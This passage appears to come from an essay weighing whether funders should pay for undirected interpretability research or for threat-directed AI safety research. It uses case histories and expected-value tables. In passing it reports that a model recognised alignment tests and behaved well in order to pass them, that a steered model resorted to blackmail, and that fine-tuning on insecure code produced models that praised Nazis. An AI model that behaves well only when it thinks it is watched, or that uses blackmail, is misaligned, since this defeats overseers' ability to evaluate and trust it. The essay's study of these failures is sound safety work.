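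Inventions also differ from dangers because people can usually name the need for an invention beforehand, which makes directed research look good. More than 85 per cent of Hindsight's technological events happened after people working on an application had defined the problem. A missile designer knows that a guidance computer is too heavy and can ask for a lighter one. Nobody could have asked why training on insecure code makes a model praise Nazis until someone had seen it happen. Hindsight therefore mostly tests directed research on needs that people could already name, and the AI cases also suggest that directed research does well on such needs. Hindsight's low figure for undirected science is very weak evidence about dangers that nobody has named.

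The high figure from TRACES is also hard to apply to AI failure modes. Undirected science can help people build something without revealing what might go wrong with it. TRACES stopped recording events once each innovation existed, so its chart for the contraceptive pill would leave out later research on side effects. Medicine is a closer comparison because it deals with harm, but Comroe and Dripps started from treatments for diseases that doctors already recognised.

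The time scales differ too. Hindsight found that directed basic research reached a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In AI, people can use an undirected finding almost immediately, as OpenAI seems to have done with glitch tokens. Undirected study of neural networks therefore doesn't face the long wait that helped keep undirected research out of Hindsight's count. But the leads estimated for the AI cases are mostly between one and three years, and a difference of that size would hardly show up in a history that traces inventions over several decades.

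## What the answer implies for funding undirected study

A funder who knows that threat-directed researchers would have taken two more years to find a failure still doesn't know whether undirected study of neural networks deserves more money. The case for funding it has five premises:

1. People found important failure modes while they were not looking for threats.
2. Threat-directed researchers would have found those failures too late, or would have described them less usefully.
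3. The discoveries came from undirected study, rather than from luck, engineering or other safety research.
4. More undirected study would lead to more discoveries of this kind.
5. Those discoveries would be worth more than what the same money would achieve in threat-directed research.

The first three are about the past, and the cases give some evidence for each. A funder also needs the last two, but there is much less evidence for them.

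### What the known cases support

People certainly found failure modes by accident, and a failure that looks trivial at first can become serious. Arguably, few of these discoveries have mattered so far, since glitch tokens mostly garble text and knowing about superposition has probably prevented few mistakes. But Claude's remark about the pizza test in 2024 also seemed like a curiosity. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero in Anthropic's alignment tests of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to being tested from the model's activations, a technique called *steering*, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

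The premise about delay holds, but the delays are modest. Threat-directed research would have found adversarial examples, superposition and emergent misalignment an estimated one to two and a half years later than they were found. Such delays matter even to a company that replaces its models every few months, because these failures carried over from one model to the next, so a warning about one model also applied to its successors. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Threat-directed researchers would probably also have described superposition less usefully, as a cause of false alarms in lie detectors.

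The claim that undirected study produced the accidental discoveries has less support. Only three of the seven came from it: adversarial examples, superposition and glitch tokens. The others came from safety research on a different question, ordinary use, product testing and a hacking evaluation. Someone could reasonably count emergent misalignment as undirected too, but it had the shortest lead of the three main cases.

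Luck is also hard to separate from curiosity. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered Google DeepMind's post with the story of Galileo, who heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609 and built a better one with Venetian glass. The Venetian senators doubled his salary after he showed them distant ships through it. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long struggled with the deepest scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the post. Galileo was lucky to find the moons, but his earlier work had prepared him to understand them.

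The story also makes it harder to assign credit for discoveries, because practical and undirected work draw on each other. Galileo's curiosity depended on lenses that craftsmen had developed to sell spectacles. Bau wants to know what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use. He doesn't defend curiosity as a way to find dangers, so a funder who cares only about safety can't rely on his argument.

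### Whether more study would find more failures

In 2021 Olah argued that developers of ordinary software catch unanticipated problems largely by reading and reasoning about the code, because testing mostly catches problems that somebody thought of. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so he wanted researchers to make it possible. He was also optimistic that a newcomer could reliably find a new feature, work out how the network computes it, and have a fairly interesting result. But the largest piece of a network that anyone had explained this way had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model.

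Two years later Stephen Casper, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was less hopeful. He told Filan that interpretability had been popular in AI safety since about 2017, and that people were still promising much the same from basic science without having made remarkable progress. Casper preferred engineering tests because powerful AI might arrive soon, because most interpretability research in AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, and because he thought tests show more clearly whether a field is making progress. He had helped build a test of whether interpretability tools can find backdoors hidden in a network.

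Because the researchers planted the backdoor, they know when a tool has succeeded, which is an advantage over cataloguing neurons. But the test contains only failures that somebody thought of planting, so a tool that scores well might miss something like emergent misalignment, which doesn't need a secret trigger.

The Google DeepMind team reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activations, but later concluded that these measurements had taught it little about whether autoencoders could make a network readable. The team now recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and measure progress on a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that stands in for that goal. For example, one group gives a model a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it.

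Under the new approach, researchers can explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then have to show that what they found predicts something testable. If they can't, they should usually drop it. The team accepts that some researchers should do open-ended basic science, though its members disagree about how much to prioritise it. But the team expects that too many researchers already choose such work because they find it appealing.

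Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Neel Nanda's post that asking researchers for a theory of how their work will have an impact steers them away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Nanda broadly agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought that aiming for a revolution might reduce the risks even more or might waste a lot of time. Ngo later clarified that his harshest criticism was of other parts of AI safety, and that interpretability was one of roughly two areas that seemed robustly good to him.

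Newton and Darwin are weak evidence about how to spend the next grant, because we remember them for succeeding and don't count the curious people whose work led nowhere. We can do a little better by applying the two-week rule to the AI cases. Szegedy could have passed it by predicting that his altered pictures would fool a second network and then checking. Rumbelow and Watkins only needed to ask ChatGPT to repeat some strange words, and Betley's first check took a few questions. But research on superposition took about two years to get from hypothesis to demonstration, and the demonstration used toy networks. Google DeepMind holds work on toy networks to a higher standard because their quirks may not carry over to real models.

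One of the team's own examples is a similar exception. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two asking what a language model's "Assistant" character is, with no clear goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. The team concedes in its post that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task. It also notes that other researchers may not be able to copy the methods of Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. The two-week rule would therefore have kept most of the accidental discoveries but might have lost the one that took longest to develop.

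*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) provides the best evidence that long projects make progress. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. By 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it had trained to be easy to understand. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer all at once that several assumptions were wrong.

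Gao admits that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on his field's strictest tests. A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, since nobody could check that a huge network has no hidden structure without tracking all its detail. A more immediate problem for the funding argument is that none of Gao's examples is a new failure mode, and finding a simpler explanation of a network is not the same as finding one. More undirected study would probably uncover more failures, but we don't know how many, and researchers may already have found the easy ones.

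### What it is worth to know something sooner

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. Its value is only what people gain by having the information sooner. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage to explain a rude joke about winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, who may have solved a very hard problem that someone else would soon have solved anyway. Bostrom thinks a small head start is most likely to be valuable when people can use the result at once, or when it leads to other important and urgent work.

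Haggstrom broadly agrees but notes a puzzle. Two groups of mathematicians announced proofs of the same conjecture on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had found it. Then neither group achieved anything by Bostrom's standard, because the other would have supplied the proof, yet together they brought it forward by ten years. The two 2013 papers on fooling classifiers raise the same puzzle if we describe their finding broadly.

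The puzzle matters less to a funder, who has to decide before anyone knows which group will succeed. Suppose each group independently has a 50 per cent chance of proving the conjecture. Funding one group gains five years on average. Funding the second as well gains another two and a half, because its proof matters only if the first group fails. Both grants are therefore worth something at the time the funder decides.

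It is also hard to know when people will need a result. A reader of Haggstrom's post gives the example of a theorem, more than a hundred years old, that Google's search engine originally relied on. A fifty-year delay in discovering it would not have harmed Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have, and nobody could have known this at the time. Haggstrom replies that researchers have to set priorities somehow, and that uncertainty is no reason to stop trying.

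### Two grants compared

Suppose a funder can give $1 million either to an undirected study of how language models work or to a team looking for ways to attack AI agents. One unit of value is the harm that defenders prevent by learning of a typical important failure one year earlier. Every number in the table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Undirected grant | Threat-directed grant |
|---|---|---|
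| Chance of finding an important new failure | 5% | 30% |
| Expected lead if it does, up to 3 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |
| Value of each year of lead | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Expected value of the grant | 0.06 units | 0.15 units |

The threat-directed team is more likely to find a failure mode because it knows where to look, but its lead is shorter because other teams are looking in the same place. The three discoveries from undirected study came an estimated 1.7 years or so, on average, before threat-directed researchers would have made them. Another undirected project might have made them sooner than that, so the table uses a lead of 1.2 years.

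On these assumptions, the threat-directed grant is worth two and a half times as much. The next table changes one assumption about the undirected grant at a time.

| Changed assumption | Value of the undirected grant |
|---|---|
| Nobody else would find the failure within 3 years | 0.15 units |
| The failure does three times as much harm | 0.18 units |
| The chance of a discovery is 20% | 0.24 units |
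| The chance of a discovery is 0.5% | 0.006 units |

A longer lead can't by itself put the undirected grant ahead, because even at the three-year maximum the two grants are worth the same. The undirected grant would be better if failures nobody has named were usually much more harmful than named ones, but superposition and glitch tokens don't suggest that they are. The estimated chance of a discovery matters most, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

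The number of known discoveries provides a check on that chance. If undirected study uncovered three important failures in the decade from 2013, a 5 per cent chance per million-dollar grant implies that only 60 such projects were carried out worldwide in that time. The real number was probably far higher. If it was 600, the chance would be 0.5 per cent.

But the 30 per cent chance assumed for threat-directed research fails the same check. If $1 million pays for ten papers, the 11,000 papers on attacks and defences that NIST counted amount to 1,100 grants. At 30 per cent each, those grants would have uncovered 330 important new failures, and probably no one could list a tenth of that number. If the true figure was ten, the chance per grant was about 0.9 per cent. With both chances corrected, the undirected grant is worth 0.006 units and the threat-directed one about 0.0045, which reverses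 their order.

The result therefore depends mainly on how many important failures each kind of research uncovers per dollar, and the numbers used here are rough guesses, not counts. The comparison also leaves out other benefits. Threat-directed researchers spend much of their money on fixing known failures, while undirected researchers develop tools that others later use to look for threats. On the present evidence, a funder has no good reason to think either grant is clearly better.

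### Findings that also speed up AI

Basic findings about neural networks can also help people build more powerful ones, which might bring dangers sooner. Szegedy's paper is a mild example, since training on altered pictures made a small network more accurate on ordinary ones. On the first table's figures, a 6 per cent chance of speeding up AI enough to do one unit of harm would cancel the value of the undirected grant.

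Researchers debated this risk in the comments on evhub's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Raemon worried that a little understanding could be worse than none if it let developers build capable systems without making them safe. Shah replied that in nearly every technical field, people make things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work. He thought Raemon's worry depended on extra assumptions about how close developers were to that dangerous middle stage. Olah argued that methods that don't depend on understanding were far ahead, so interpretability would improve safety well before it made AI more capable. His best example of a practical gain was work on the checkerboard patterns that networks leave in generated images, and he said even that was mostly about getting models to do what people intended.

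Olah was defending his own field, and the 2019 judgement may no longer hold. But if ambitious interpretability has produced as little practical benefit as Google DeepMind now thinks, it has probably not sped up AI much either. Threat-directed research can also speed up AI, since a team that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks makes it more useful for programming. This risk should affect the choice between the two kinds of research only to the extent that one speeds up AI more than the other, and there is little sign of a large difference.

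### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

Recent calls for proposals mostly start from risks. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million in five months, and more if it received enough good proposals. It also published a guide to 21 research directions, in areas such as adversarial testing, model transparency and theoretical approaches to alignment. An undirected project could fit under transparency. However, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who want to work with the grant-making team, mentions assessing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is. Importance is hard to assess when a researcher doesn't know what she will find.

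The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is more explicit. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks for work on preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or on designing systems that don't attempt them. It also welcomes projects on these questions that fall outside its published list of problems, so it specifies the harm to prevent but leaves the method fairly open.

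The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences issued two calls for proposals in 2026. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $5 million, and possibly more, for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. The second call has more room for basic science, though Schmidt Sciences still asks applicants to connect their work to risk.

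Schmidt Sciences names deception in its interpretability call. Five years earlier, Olah had asked for interpretability methods that make no assumptions about what a network computes. The two requests came from different funders, so the contrast doesn't prove a trend. Researchers can also describe curiosity-driven work as safety research, as some heart scientists may have done by adding a sentence about patients. Funders may therefore be paying for more undirected study than their calls suggest.

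UK AISI received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project's first round and chose 60 grantees, fewer than 8 per cent. If it had set aside a grant for undirected study, it would have had to turn down one more proposal it wanted to fund. The undirected grant should therefore be compared with the last proposal funded, which was probably less promising than the average funded proposal.

### Whether automated researchers change the balance

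Bostrom suggests postponing some deep questions because more capable successors, perhaps machines, could answer them better. The same reasoning could apply to undirected study if AI systems learn to do research. If automated researchers could find all the failures in the comparison a year from now, no discovery today could have a lead of more than a year. In the earlier constant-rate model, this limit would reduce the undirected grant's expected lead from 1.2 years to about 0.7, and the threat-directed grant's from 0.5 to about 0.43. Automation would therefore reduce the value of undirected study more, because its leads are longer.

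But this assumes that automated researchers would notice failures nobody had described to them. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers doesn't test this assumption, because it gave them the target failures in advance. Success on such a task shows that AI systems can work on a problem somebody has already named. That ability would mainly make threat-directed research cheaper.

Even tests that hide the answer can reveal part of it. In the hidden-goal exercise, the investigators had the model's training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Google DeepMind points out that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. A better test would give an automated researcher a model with an unusual failure and ask only for a report on how the model behaves. The failure would have to be discovered after the researcher's training data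 ended, because otherwise the researcher might reproduce a description of it from that data.

Automated researchers could also make undirected study more productive. A commenter on Gao's post hopes AI systems will do much of the work of understanding networks, and thinks people's work now could help prepare for that. If so, a funder should favour projects that produce methods and data for automated researchers to use later, rather than explanations of one model that will soon be out of date.

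### Four ways to pay for accidental discoveries

The cheapest option is to give threat-directed researchers free time to explore, such as two weeks a year, or about 4 per cent of a project's time. Emergent misalignment is the clearest case for this, and Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is another. That work began when the team wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model resorted to blackmail more often. Teams under pressure to show results may never use the free time, however. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and measurable improvements end up putting the measurable improvements first. A funder could reduce this pressure by paying for the free weeks separately and not asking for results from them.

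A funder could also reward people for reporting anomalies. A small payment for a short public report might have made Szegedy's photographs public sooner, or given the people who used Anthropic's helpful-only models a reason to look more closely. The main cost would be checking the reports. If each took a day to check and one in 200 revealed an important failure, each discovery would take about a year of one person's work. Both numbers are guesses, but even if they are several times too optimistic, this could be cheaper than finding failures through million-dollar grants. The reports would need to be public, because Preamble's private warning about prompt injection didn't help people building on GPT-3.

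Broad searches with no fixed target are a third possibility. Asking a model to repeat every token would have revealed glitch tokens, and asking every fine-tuned model a few dozen ordinary questions would probably have revealed emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind searched the transcripts from part of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found signs that the model recognised tests, along with outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". The team says this work was much less productive before they had a goal in mind, so a completely open search may be wasteful. Broad searches are also limited to what they record, so no number of transcripts would have revealed superposition.

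Separate grants make most sense for slow projects of that kind, which don't fit into two free weeks and produce no odd behaviour to report. But researchers at Google, Anthropic and a safety training programme made the three discoveries that came from undirected study, so it isn't clear that the next one depends on a grant. It seems sensible to try the three cheaper options first and give perhaps one grant in ten to undirected study, partly to find out how often it works. A funder that makes 60 grants a round would then make 30 undirected grants in five rounds. If each grant has a 5 per cent chance of producing an important discovery, the chance of at least one discovery from the 30 is 79 per cent. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance, that falls to 14 per cent. A funder that saw no discoveries after five rounds would have good reason to believe the lower figure and spend the money elsewhere.
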